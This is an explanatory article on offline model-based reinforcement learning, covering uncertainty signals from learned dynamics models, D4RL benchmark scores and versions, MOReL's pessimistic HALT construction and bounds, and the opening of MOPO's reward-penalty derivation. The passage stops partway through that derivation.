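# Model-based prediction errors as out-of-distribution signals in offline and multi-agent reinforcement learning

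## Offline learning, learned models and three ways to measure their errors

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that makes a series of decisions, by scoring the results with a numerical reward. The agent may fail without any outward sign in situations unlike those in its training, and out-of-distribution detection tries to identify such situations. One approach uses a learned model to predict what the world, or another agent, will do next, and flags cases where the predictions are uncertain or wrong. Much of this work developed in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from recorded data and cannot check a guess by trying it.

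### States, actions and returns

At each time step the environment is in some state $s$. For a simulated walking robot, the state is a list of joint positions and velocities. The agent picks an action $a$, such as a set of motor torques, and receives a reward $r$. The environment then moves to a next state $s'$, drawn from a probability distribution $P(s' \mid s,a)$ called the dynamics. The agent chooses actions using a policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

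The agent's objective is the discounted return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t\right], \qquad 0<\gamma<1.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. A value function gives the expected discounted return from a particular starting point. $V^{\pi}(s)$ starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$, while $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ from then on. The Bellman equation ties them together,

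$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[r+\gamma V^{\pi}(s')\right],$$

and many algorithms learn by nudging their estimate of the left side towards their estimate of the right.

### Learning from a fixed record

An offline dataset is a fixed record of transitions $(s,a,r,s')$ that the learner cannot add to. The behaviour policy is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the record, such as a human driver or a half-trained controller. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the field's standard benchmark, names robotics, autonomous driving and healthcare as areas that could benefit from offline learning.

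A learner that copies the behaviour policy, a method known as behaviour cloning, will do only about as well as the data. Offline reinforcement learning aims to do better. Fu and colleagues give the example of a dataset with some trips from A to B and others from B to C, which a good learner can combine into a trip from A to C that isn't in the dataset. The new policy has to depart from the behaviour policy to improve on it, and this departure causes the difficulty.

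An action that the behaviour policy never took in some state has no recorded outcome. It may also lead to a state that is not in the data, where no action has a recorded outcome. Suppose a policy has a 5% chance of leaving recorded behaviour at each step and never returns once it has left. The chance that it is still following recorded behaviour after 50 steps is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%.

Value estimation makes the problem worse. To estimate how good $s'$ is, a typical algorithm takes the highest $Q$ over all actions available there. The values for actions missing from the dataset are extrapolations, and the maximum picks out those that are too high. An online learner would try the action, receive less reward than predicted and correct the estimate, but in offline learning the error stays and the Bellman equation passes it back to earlier states. Fu and colleagues note that standard algorithms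 can produce diverging $Q$ values even on expert trajectories. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern in a maze task, where the algorithm predicted higher values the smaller and poorer the dataset was, while its policies earned little reward.

### Dynamics models and rollouts

A dynamics model is a learned function that predicts the next state, and often the reward, from the current state and action. Training one is ordinary supervised learning, with $(s,a)$ as the input and the recorded $s'$ as the answer. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual design, in which the network outputs a whole Gaussian distribution, with a mean $\mu(s,a)$ and a spread $\sigma(s,a)$. The training procedure adjusts the weights to make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible. For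 a one-dimensional state, this amounts to minimising

$$\frac{(s'-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\log\sigma$$

averaged over the dataset.

Learned models are attractive because physics does not depend on which policy is acting. A model of how a leg responds to torque is useful to any policy, so even recordings of random movements can in principle help train a good gait. The training program uses the model to generate rollouts. It starts from a recorded state, samples an action from the current policy, samples the next state from the model, feeds that state back in, and repeats for $k$ steps. The policy then learns from these simulated transitions much as it would from real ones.

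Because each prediction becomes the next input, errors can compound. Take deterministic dynamics and a fixed sequence of actions. Let the model be wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ on any single step, and let the true dynamics stretch a gap between two states by at most a factor $L$. The gap $e_k$ between the imagined and the real state after $k$ steps then obeys

$$e_{k+1}\le L\,e_k+\varepsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e_k\le \varepsilon\,\frac{L^k-1}{L-1}\quad (L\neq 1).$$

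With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $L=1.1$, the bound after 20 steps is 0.57, or 57 times the one-step error. This is a worst case, and it assumes that $\varepsilon$ bounds the one-step error at every state the rollout visits, which is doubtful once the rollout leaves the data. In actual rollouts, Lu and colleagues found that errors occur as spikes, after which a rollout can return to valid states, and that longer rollouts give more chances for a spike.

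Model errors do more harm than they would if the policy ran into them at random, because the optimiser searches for high reward and so favours actions whose reward the model overestimates. Suppose ten actions each truly earn 1.0, and the model gets nine of them right but predicts 3.0 for the tenth, which never appears in the dataset. The optimiser will choose the tenth action. If the model had predicted 0.2 instead, the policy would have avoided that action and lost nothing. When a policy earns high predicted reward by going where the dynamics model is wrong, this is called model exploitation. Lu and colleagues identify exploitative policies by checking whether the model's predicted return is much higher than the return in the real environment. An offline learner cannot make that comparison during training, and *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (He, 2023) points out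 that it also cannot explore to repair the model.

### Measuring how wrong a model is

If the true dynamics were known, there would be a clean mathematical answer. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,\hat P)=\max_{A}\left|P(A)-\hat P(A)\right|=\tfrac12\sum_{x}\left|P(x)-\hat P(x)\right|.$$

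Total variation distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no outcome in common. If a robot's actual probability of slipping is 0.3 and the model predicts 0.1, the distance is 0.2. Theorists like this measure because it limits how much a model's error can change the expected value of the next state. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, every state's value lies between 0 and 100, so a distance of 0.2 can change that expected value by at most 20.

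Two early methods, MOReL and MOPO, use this kind of reasoning. MOReL ends imagined trajectories where its models disagree, and MOPO subtracts estimated model error from the reward. Lu and colleagues stress that both use a substitute for total variation in their code, because computing it requires the true dynamics, which the learner doesn't know. Total variation is also awkward for deterministic simulators. If a model predicts 1.01 with certainty and the outcome is always 1.00, the total variation distance is 1, the same as if the model had predicted 50.

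The practical stand-ins fall into three groups that measure different things, though people often call all of them "prediction error". To tell them apart, we need to distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, so more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the process itself, which remains however much data we collect. For example, seeing more rolls of a loaded die helps us estimate its unknown bias and predict it better, but only up to a point, because each roll is still random.

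Disagreement needs an ensemble, meaning several models trained on the same task with different starting weights or data samples. It is the distance between their predictions, for example the largest gap between any two means:

$$\max_{i,j}\left\|\mu_i(s,a)-\mu_j(s,a)\right\|.$$

Ensemble members make similar predictions where data are plentiful, because they all have to fit the same outcomes. Where data are missing, each member's extrapolation depends on its starting weights and its sample, so disagreement between members is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The estimate is imperfect because members with the same architecture and data can make the same mistake.

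Predicted variance, the $\sigma^2$ that a model outputs with its forecast, needs only one model. It mostly tracks aleatoric uncertainty because, for a fixed mean, the $\sigma^2$ that minimises the training loss is the average squared error on the training data around each input. In well-covered regions, the network therefore learns how noisy the outcomes are. If the mean fits badly, however, $\sigma^2$ includes the misfit as if it were noise. Away from the data, $\sigma^2$ is itself an extrapolation, and training does not force it to grow.

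The residual is the distance between the predicted and observed next states, $\|s'-\bar\mu(s,a)\|$, where $\bar\mu$ is the model's prediction or, for an ensemble, the average prediction. It mixes inaccuracy in the model, noise, and any change in the environment since training.

| Signal | When it is available | What it reflects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disagreement | before the outcome is seen | mainly epistemic uncertainty |
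| Predicted variance | before the outcome is seen | mainly aleatoric uncertainty |
| Residual | only after the outcome is seen | both kinds, plus any change in how the world behaves |

Where each signal can be used depends on when it is available. An imagined rollout has no real outcome, so a method that tries to stop a policy from exploiting its model's errors during the rollout can use only disagreement and predicted variance. An alarm on a running system can use all three signals, but the residual arrives one step too late to prevent the action that produced it.

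Some methods add the two forecasts of uncertainty together. The total variance of an ensemble is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sigma_i^2+\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\mu_i^2-\bar\mu^2\right),$$

where the first term is the average predicted variance and the bracket is the variance of the members' means. Lu and colleagues call this a canonical choice and were surprised at how rarely offline methods used it.

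### Four models and a changed floor

Suppose that four models predict where a pushed object will come to rest, in metres. In a familiar state they predict 1.00, 1.02, 0.98 and 1.01, so the largest gap is 0.04. In an unfamiliar state, perhaps with a much harder push than any in the data, they predict 1.0, 1.8, 0.4 and 1.3, so the largest gap is 1.4. This 35-fold rise in disagreement can be computed before the object moves. If each model also gives its prediction a standard deviation of 0.05 in both states, the predicted variance doesn't distinguish them. The ensemble's total standard deviation still rises from about 0.05 to about 0.51, almost entirely because of the disagreement.

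Now return to the familiar push, but let someone polish the floor. The four models still predict about 1.0, and the object lands at 1.6. The residual is 0.6. Disagreement is still 0.04, and it could not be anything else, since it depends only on the state, the action and the models' weights, and none of these has changed. (If the state included a reading of floor friction, it would have changed, and the case would be different.)

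The harder push is an example of input shift, which statisticians call covariate shift, in which the model receives states or actions unlike those in its training data. The polished floor is an example of rule shift, or concept shift, in which familiar states and actions lead to different outcomes. An input shift changes how often each $(s,a)$ occurs, and a rule shift changes $P(s'\mid s,a)$. Disagreement can reveal an input shift but, at least at first, not a rule shift. It may rise later, because an object that slides too far soon ends up in positions that the data never covered.

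How unusual a residual is depends on the normal noise. A residual of 0.6 is 12 standard deviations if the predicted standard deviation is 0.05, so something has almost certainly changed, but it is within normal noise if the predicted standard deviation is 0.5, as it might be for a robot on a bumpy floor. This is one reason to keep predicted variance even when it is a poor detector by itself.

In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019) tested input shift in a small controlled experiment. They trained agents on a 12-by-4 grid where the agent always started in the left half and the goal was in the right, then swapped the sides. An ensemble of ten value estimates, sharing most of one network, showed higher uncertainty in the mirrored grid than in the original throughout 10,000 training episodes, so a simple threshold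 would have detected the swap. Dropout, which switches off random neurons and measures how much the output varies, takes less compute but was unreliable, and at some points in training it gave the unfamiliar grid the lower uncertainty. The ensemble predicted values rather than next states, and the world was tiny, so the result mainly supports the principle. Jeen's thesis gives a clear example of rule shift, in which agents trained on simulated robots with mass and damping at 0.5 and 1.5 times their usual values were tested at 1.0 and 2.0 times. A robot with twice the mass can stand in the same pose and respond differently to the same torque.

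To one learner, other agents are part of the environment, because the next state depends on their actions as well as its own and the learner observes only the combined result. With two agents, the first learner's transition probabilities are $P_1(s'\mid s,a_1)=\sum_{a_2}\pi_2(a_2\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a_1,a_2)$. If the other agent changes its policy $\pi_2$, the same state and action $a_1$ lead to different outcomes, which is a rule shift even though the physics has not changed. Teams can also face input shift when each agent's action is familiar but the joint action, the combination that all agents take at one step, never occurs in the data. The team-learning method MOMA-PPO addresses this problem.

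### The D4RL benchmark and its scores

Most claims that an offline method works are based on D4RL, a collection of tasks that Fu and colleagues released in 2020. Each task pairs a dataset, typically of about a million steps, with a simulator. The learner sees only the dataset, and researchers then test the finished policy in the simulator. The most important tasks for learned dynamics models use three simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics engine: Hopper (a single leg), Walker2d (two legs) and HalfCheetah (a flat, running animal).

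For each robot there are several datasets, which differ in who generated them:

- random: a policy with random, untrained weights.
- medium: a policy whose training the researchers stopped early, at roughly a third of expert performance.
- medium-replay: everything that the medium policy experienced while it was learning. Early papers call this dataset "mixed", as *Model-Based Offline Planning with Trajectory Pruning* (2021) explains.
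- medium-expert: half medium data, half expert data.
- expert: a fully trained policy.

Some papers add full-replay, which contains the expert's complete training history. The datasets are deliberately varied because a method that does well on broad, messy data may do badly on narrow data from a skilled policy, or the reverse.

Raw returns differ widely between robots, so D4RL rescales them:

$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{R-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{expert}}-R_{\text{random}}}.$$

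Here $R$ is the undiscounted sum of rewards over an episode, according to D4RL's code documentation. A random policy scores 0 and the reference expert 100. For Hopper, *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) lists reference returns of −20.27 for the random policy and 3234.3 for the expert, so a policy that earns 1607 scores 50. Scores can fall below 0 or exceed 100. On Hopper's medium-expert data, *MOPO* (2020) lists 111.9 for behaviour cloning, slightly better than the reference expert. It lists 1.6 for soft actor-critic, a strong online algorithm applied without any adjustment for offline data, because its value estimates go wrong for actions the data doesn't cover.

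The robot datasets come in versions. In December 2020 the maintainers added a set labelled v2, which, in the words of the documentation, "fixed Hopper's performance and the qpos/qvel fields", the latter being the recorded joint positions and velocities. The formula stayed the same but the training data changed, and scores moved a great deal. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran one algorithm, TD3+BC, with the same settings on both versions:

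| Dataset | Score on v0 | Score on v2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah medium | 42.8 | 48.3 |
| Hopper medium | 99.5 | 59.3 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 31.4 | 60.9 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 25.2 | 81.8 |
| Sum over all 15 datasets | 979.3 | 1013.2 |

The sums differ by only 3%, but scores on individual datasets moved by as much as 57 points, in both directions, which is more than most of the improvements that papers report. Comparisons across versions are still common. *Q-learning Decision Transformer* (2022) found that papers often leave the version unstated, and that one had compared its own v2 results with others' v0 results. Lu and colleagues point out that MOReL's published scores are on v2, which has better-performing data, and MOPO's are on v0, so part of the gap between them comes from the datasets. A fair comparison requires running both methods on the same version, as *Dual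 Alignment Maximin Optimization for Offline Model-based RL* (2025) did by retraining MOPO on v2.

Scores on these robot tasks had saturated by 2023, according to *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), so small differences near the top are weak evidence about which method is better. The meaning of a score of 100 also depends on the reference expert. Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Minari*, describe D4RL as still the default benchmark, although it runs on unmaintained software. Their replacement library includes new robot datasets whose experts achieve 1.34 times the return of D4RL's experts on HalfCheetah and 1.49 times on Walker2d, so a score of 100 on these datasets represents a better policy than a score of 100 on D4RL. Some of the new datasets also carry the label v0.

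## MOReL: ending imagined trajectories where the models disagree

A policy can exploit a dynamics model's errors only if its rollouts reach states and actions where the model is wrong. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) discourages the policy from reaching them. It labels every state-action pair as known or unknown, and a rollout that reaches an unknown pair moves to a low-reward state and stays there. This is a drastic form of pessimism, which means treating uncertain states or actions as worse than the model predicts. MOPO uses a milder form, a reward penalty that lets the rollout continue.

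### Building the pessimistic process

MOReL first fits a dynamics model $\hat P$ to the offline dataset in the usual way. The paper assumes the learner already has the reward function, although the learner could fit that too.

Next comes the unknown state-action detector. In its ideal form, it labels a pair $(s,a)$ as known if the learner can guarantee that

$$\mathrm{TV}\left(\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a),\,P(\cdot\mid s,a)\right)\le\alpha,$$

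where $\alpha$ is a small tolerance, and as unknown otherwise. Because the label depends on a guarantee, a pair can count as unknown even though the model happens to be accurate there. A pair that never occurs in the dataset can also count as known, if enough similar data surround it. That gives the policy some room to leave recorded behaviour, which methods that tie it directly to the behaviour policy tend to deny it.

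The learner then builds a pessimistic Markov decision process. (A Markov decision process is the standard name for a set of states and actions together with their rewards and transition probabilities.) It is a copy of the learned world with one extra state, HALT, which has no exit and pays $-\kappa$ at every step. A known pair keeps its reward and the model's prediction of what follows. An unknown pair keeps its reward too, but leads to HALT with certainty, so its value is

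$$\hat Q_p(s,a)=r(s,a)-\kappa\left(\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots\right)=r(s,a)-\frac{\gamma\kappa}{1-\gamma}.$$

The last step is planning, which means finding a good policy for this modified world. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can do this, and it can start from a copy of the behaviour policy to save time.

A small example shows the effect. Take $\gamma=0.9$ and a HALT reward of −1. In some state, action A is known and earns 0.5 per step forever, so it is worth $0.5/(1-0.9)=5$. Action B is unknown, and the model predicts that it earns 1 per step forever. A planner that trusts the model values B at 10 and picks it. In the pessimistic process, B still earns its predicted 1 on the first step, but every later step is spent in HALT:

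$$1-(0.9+0.9^2+0.9^3+\dots)=1-9=-8.$$

The planner now chooses A. (The paper's prose, unlike its formula, gives the HALT reward to the unknown action itself. B would then be worth −10, and the planner would still choose A.) If the model was wrong about B, the detector has prevented model exploitation. If the model was right, the policy has lost half the available value. An offline learner cannot find out which happened.

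The reward for HALT must be no higher than any reward in the real task. If every action in a task gave a reward of −2 per step and HALT gave −1, the planner would favor unknown actions because they lead to HALT. The theory therefore assumes that all rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, and sets the HALT reward to $-R_{\max}$.

The division into known and unknown states is older than offline deep learning. Kearns and Singh's E3 algorithm (2002) and Brafman and Tennenholtz's R-MAX (2001) used it to guide exploration by online agents. R-MAX gives unknown states the highest possible reward so that the agent will visit them. An offline learner can't visit them to collect more data, so MOReL keeps the division but penalizes unknown states instead.

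### What the theorem guarantees

Let $J(\pi)$ be the true value of a policy and $\hat J_p(\pi)$ its value in the pessimistic process. The paper's main theorem bounds the difference from both sides. Two of its terms appear on both sides, so it helps to collect them first:

$$E=\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathrm{TV}(\rho_0,\hat\rho_0)+\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha.$$

The theorem then reads

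$$J(\pi)-E-\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{T}\right]\;\le\;\hat J_p(\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi)+E.$$

The first term of $E$ accounts for the difference between the true distribution of starting states, $\rho_0$, and the learner's estimate, $\hat\rho_0$. Every discounted return lies between $-R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so starting in a different state can change the return by at most $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The total variation distance between the two distributions limits how often that happens.

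The second term covers model error on known pairs. At each step, the model's next state differs from the real one with probability at most $\alpha$, so the probability that the modeled and real trajectories have diverged by step $t$ is at most $t\alpha$. After they diverge, their rewards can differ by up to $2R_{\max}$ at each step. Summing $2R_{\max}\,\gamma^t\,t\alpha$ over all $t$ gives the formula.

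The remaining term contains the hitting time $T$, the number of steps the policy runs in the real environment before it first takes an unknown action. From then on, the pessimistic process yields the worst possible return, while the real environment might yield the best. The difference is again $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, discounted by $\gamma^T$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $R_{\max}=1$, this term is 20 if the policy takes an unknown action immediately, about 7 if it does so after ten steps, and about 0.1 after fifty. If the policy never takes an unknown action, $T$ is infinite and the term is zero.

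The hitting time appears only in the lower bound. The pessimistic process can therefore undervalue a policy by a large amount but overvalue it by no more than $E$. This limit on overvaluation holds for every policy, including one an optimiser selected for its high imagined return, so it rules out serious model exploitation as long as $E$ is small.

With $\gamma=0.99$, $R_{\max}=1$ and $\alpha=0.01$, the second term of $E$ is 198, while possible returns range only from −100 to 100. The bound therefore gives almost no information unless the model is far more accurate. It is more useful for explaining why the design makes sense than for predicting how well a trained robot will walk.

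Using both sides of the theorem together, the paper shows that the learned policy falls short of the best policy $\pi^*$ by at most

$$\epsilon_\pi+2E+\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{T^*}\right],$$

where $\epsilon_\pi$ is the planner's own error and $T^*$ is the hitting time of the best policy. With more data of the same kind, $E$ goes to zero. The last term stays if the best policy does things that the behaviour policy never did. A similar argument compares the learned policy with the behaviour policy. With enough data, everything that the behaviour policy does becomes known, so its hitting time is infinite and MOReL should, with high probability, do at least as well apart from the planner's error.

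### The cost of missing coverage

Kidambi and colleagues prove that no offline method can avoid a loss like the hitting-time term in general, by constructing an environment where every method fails. It is a chain of states with three actions in each, and the only reward is at the far end. Most episodes start at that end, but a few start at the beginning, where the behaviour policy moves back and forth between the first two states. The dataset therefore doesn't show which action leads onwards from the second state or any later one. With $\gamma=0.99$ the chain has about 46 steps, and the best policy walks straight along it. A policy learned from the dataset has to guess, and takes at least 10,000 steps on average to reach the end, by which time discounting has removed practically all of the reward.

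To state the result in general, let $\epsilon$ be a limit on the discounted share of its time that the best policy spends on pairs missing from the dataset. Write $\ell$ for the natural logarithm of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is about 4.6 at $\gamma=0.99$. For small enough $\epsilon$, there are environments in which every offline method loses at least

$$\frac{\epsilon\,R_{\max}}{4\,\ell\,(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

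With unlimited data and a perfect planner, MOReL loses at most $2R_{\max}\,\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. The paper describes this upper bound as matching the lower bound up to a logarithmic factor, but with the constants included, they differ by a factor of $8\ell$, or about 37 at $\gamma=0.99$. A better method might therefore have a smaller worst-case loss, but the lower bound rules out reducing it to zero.

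The chain is a worst case because an action's effect in one state gives no information about its effect in the next. A robot's physics is much more regular, and a model may predict correctly even where data is missing. How much missing coverage reduces performance on a real task therefore depends on how well the model generalises and on whether the detector can distinguish the model's accurate predictions from its inaccurate ones.

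### Replacing the guarantee with four networks

Since the learner can't compute the ideal detector, Kidambi and colleagues substitute an ensemble of four networks in their code. They label a pair as unknown when the largest distance between any two of the four mean predictions exceeds a threshold:

$$\text{threshold}=\mu_d+\beta\,\sigma_d.$$

Here $\mu_d$ and $\sigma_d$ are the mean and standard deviation of the disagreement over the pairs in the dataset. The experimenters try $\beta=0,5,10$ and so on, until the threshold equals the largest disagreement in the dataset. If the mean is 0.02, the standard deviation 0.03 and the maximum 0.62, the candidate thresholds are 0.02, 0.17, 0.32, 0.47 and 0.62. The four models of the pushed object were 0.04 apart for the familiar push and 1.4 apart for the hard one, so the rollout would end on the hard push at every threshold and on the familiar push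 only at the lowest.

When the detector fires, the code ends the rollout with one large negative reward instead of keeping the agent in HALT forever. Unlike the change of detector, this simplification is harmless, because −1 per step forever is worth the same as a single −10 when $\gamma=0.9$.

Most importantly, the detector doesn't compare the networks with the true dynamics, so it calls a state-action pair known if all four networks make the same mistake about it. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) gives a definition that partly fixes this. It considers all models that fit the dataset nearly as well as the best one does, and calls a pair known only if any two of those models agree on its reward and next state to within a tolerance. This definition depends only on the data, whereas the original requires the true dynamics. With suitable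 tolerances, every pair it calls known is also known under the original definition. Li and colleagues note that their version is also closer to MOReL's code, which measures disagreement within an ensemble.

Four networks are a tiny sample of the models that fit the data, so the largest gap among them can be much smaller than the largest gap overall. One step in the proof by Li and colleagues shows that if the set of possible models is unrestricted, every pair missing from the dataset is unknown, because two models can fit the data equally well and predict very different rewards for that pair. When four trained networks agree about a missing pair, they do so because they share an architecture and a training procedure and extrapolate in similar ways. MOReL relies on this shared tendency to go beyond the dataset, but the same tendency can make it confidently wrong.

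The tolerance and the threshold also have different units, since the tolerance $\alpha$ is a difference in probability and the threshold is a distance between predicted states. In the earlier push example, the predictions are 0.04 apart and the standard deviation is 0.05. Two Gaussians with that separation have a total variation distance of 0.31, which is far too large for the theorem to be useful. A detector that enforced a small $\alpha$ would label almost everything on a precise robot as unknown. The practical threshold is looser, but it doesn't correspond to any value of $\alpha$, so the guarantee doesn't carry over. The approach also addresses only one source of failure. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that uncertainty penalties are always zero when the true dynamics replace the learned model.

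Kidambi and colleagues tuned the threshold parameter $\beta$ for each dataset and the HALT reward for each robot by running policies in the real environment. The learning algorithm did not train on those runs, but they would not be possible in a truly offline setting. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues found in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (2025) that this practice is common and usually undocumented. They argue that because the amount of tuning varies between papers, published scores partly measure the tuning budget and are often not directly comparable.

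### Results on simulated robots

The main experiments used Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and a four-legged robot called Ant. For each robot, Kidambi and colleagues trained a policy partway and recorded five datasets of a million steps each. One came from that policy alone, and the other four mixed it with noisier versions and random actions. They compared MOReL with published results for BCQ, BEAR and several variants of BRAC, which all keep the learned policy close to the behaviour policy.

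MOReL had the best average return in 12 of the 20 settings, and the next best method, a BRAC variant, in 5. MOReL won on all five Ant datasets and all five Hopper datasets, but on only two of the Walker2d datasets and none of the HalfCheetah ones. On Hopper with the partly trained policy's data, it reached 3642, compared with 2774 for the best earlier method. The earlier methods had the advantage of being tuned separately for each random seed, while MOReL used the same settings for all seeds.

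The paper also reports scores on D4RL. CQL, the strongest rival there, lowers its value estimates for actions outside the data. These are scores from 2020, averaged here over the random, medium, medium-replay and medium-expert datasets of each robot:

| Robot | MOReL | CQL | MOPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 87.8 | 64.3 | 32.7 |
| Walker2d | 65.1 | 53.2 | 28.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 40.3 | 47.1 | 48.3 |
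| All twelve datasets | 64.4 | 54.9 | 36.6 |

Most of MOReL's lead over CQL comes from two datasets. MOReL is ahead by a total of 115 points across all twelve, and 88 of those points come from Hopper's random and medium-replay datasets. The lead over MOPO is harder to interpret because, as the previous section explained, MOReL was scored on v2 of the datasets and MOPO on v0. On HalfCheetah, MOPO is ahead despite its older data. The overall average therefore doesn't reliably show which method suits a given robot.

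Kidambi and colleagues tested the detector more directly by removing it and running the same planner in the learned model. This version did better than one might expect, with returns comparable to those of BCQ and BEAR. But on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, its performance could fall quickly after a few hundred policy updates, as one would expect once the policy had learned to exploit the model's errors. With the detector, returns rose almost steadily and stayed high. This stability matters more offline than online, where an experimenter could watch the real return and stop training at its peak.

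With the detector, the return in the pessimistic process also tracked the real return closely during training and never exceeded it by much. This is encouraging because the theorem implies it only for the ideal detector, and these experiments used the four-network version. If the same held on other tasks, a learner could use the pessimistic return to judge a policy before running it.

The quality of the data made a large difference, as the lower bound suggests it can. The following returns are for datasets of equal size, one from an untrained random policy and one from the partly trained policy:

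| Robot | Random data | Partly trained data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 2354 | 3642 |
| HalfCheetah | 2698 | 6028 |
| Walker2d | 1290 | 3709 |
| Ant | 1001 | 3663 |

Even so, the Hopper policy learned from random movements earned about twice the return of the partly trained policy used to collect the other dataset, which earned 1202. The model evidently generalised well beyond the behaviour in its training data here.

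Hopper scores may also overstate how good pessimistic methods are, because these methods can do well there even when trained on the wrong rewards. Li and colleagues tested several of them on data with deliberately wrong rewards. On D4RL's Hopper medium data, ATAC scored 94.0 with every reward set to zero, compared with 84.8 with the true rewards and 53.3 for behaviour cloning. They attribute this to pessimistic policies learning to stay within the data for as long as possible. Hopper's recordings stop when the robot falls, so staying within the data means staying upright, which accounts for much of a good score. They prove that MOReL has the same tendency, although their experiments used other methods. A high Hopper score is therefore good evidence that a policy avoids unfamiliar states, but weaker evidence that it has found the most rewarding behaviour among familiar ones.

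### Cutting a rollout without a penalty

MOReL stops a rollout where the models disagree and gives the policy a large penalty for reaching that point. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method, NEUBAY, that also stops a rollout when disagreement passes a threshold, but without the penalty. It uses its ordinary value estimate for the steps that would have followed. NEUBAY treats each ensemble member as one possible version of the world and trains a policy to do well on average across them. The policy takes its own history as input, so after deployment it can infer which version it is in and adjust.

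They illustrate the difference with a choice between two slot machines. The first pays out half the time, and the dataset contains only plays of that machine. The ensemble's disagreement is about ten times as large for the second machine. With a large enough penalty for disagreement, the agent plays the first machine forever, just as the planner in the earlier example settled for action A. Without the penalty, the agent tries the second machine briefly and keeps whichever is better. The agent loses a little if the second machine is worse and gains a lot if that machine is better.

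On 33 benchmark datasets, NEUBAY performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods and set new best results on 7, with rollouts that commonly ran for 64 to 512 steps. On the more realistic tasks, it did best when the data were low quality, or medium quality with moderate coverage. Disagreement thus remains useful for deciding where to stop trusting a model, even without a HALT state. However, the policy may try unfamiliar actions after deployment, which is acceptable when playing a slot machine but may not be when treating a patient or driving a car.

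## MOPO: subtracting estimated model error from the reward

MOReL sorts state-action pairs into known and unknown, and one step into the unknown costs the policy everything that would have followed. Yu, Thomas and colleagues, in *MOPO*, proposed a gentler rule at about the same time, which charges the policy for model error in proportion to its size. At each imagined step the policy receives

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),$$

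where $u$ estimates how wrong the dynamics model is about that step and $\lambda$ sets the price. A slightly doubtful prediction costs a little and a very doubtful one costs a lot. The formula comes from an exact expression for how badly a model misjudges a policy.

### From a wrong step to a wrong return

Let $J(\pi)$ be the policy's true return and $\hat J(\pi)$ its return in the learned model, with the same rewards in both. When the model gets one step wrong, the damage is the difference between the value of the next state it predicts and the value of the real next state:

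$$G(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat P}\left[V^{\pi}(s')\right]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\left[V^{\pi}(s')\right].$$

Both terms use the true value function. If the model predicts a next state worth 8 and the real one is worth 5, $G$ is 3.

The telescoping lemma adds up these one-step differences. Let $W_j$ be the expected return from following the model for the first $j$ steps and the real environment from then on. Then $W_0$ is the true return, and $W_j$ approaches the model's return as $j$ grows, so

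$$\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)=(W_1-W_0)+(W_2-W_1)+(W_3-W_2)+\dots$$

The intermediate terms cancel, like the sections of a folding telescope. $W_j$ and $W_{j+1}$ differ in only one respect, which is whether the environment or the model supplies the state after step $j$. Their difference is therefore $\gamma^{j+1}\,\mathbb{E}[G(s_j,a_j)]$, and the sum is

$$\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,G(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

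With $\gamma=0.9$, a $G$ of 3 at step 10 makes the model overestimate the return by $3\times0.9^{11}$, or about 0.94.

This is an equality, and the states on the right come from model rollouts, which the learner can generate freely. A learner that knew $G$ could compute the policy's true return using only these rollouts, by subtracting $\gamma G$ from each reward in them. But $G$ depends on the true dynamics and the true value function, and an offline learner has neither. MOPO deals with the value function first.

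### Replacing the value gap with a distance

Consider every function $f$ of the next state whose values lie between −1 and 1. The largest amount by which the average of such a function can differ between the model and the real dynamics is

$$d(\hat P,P)=\sup_{|f|\le1}\left|\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[f(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{P}[f(s')]\right|.$$

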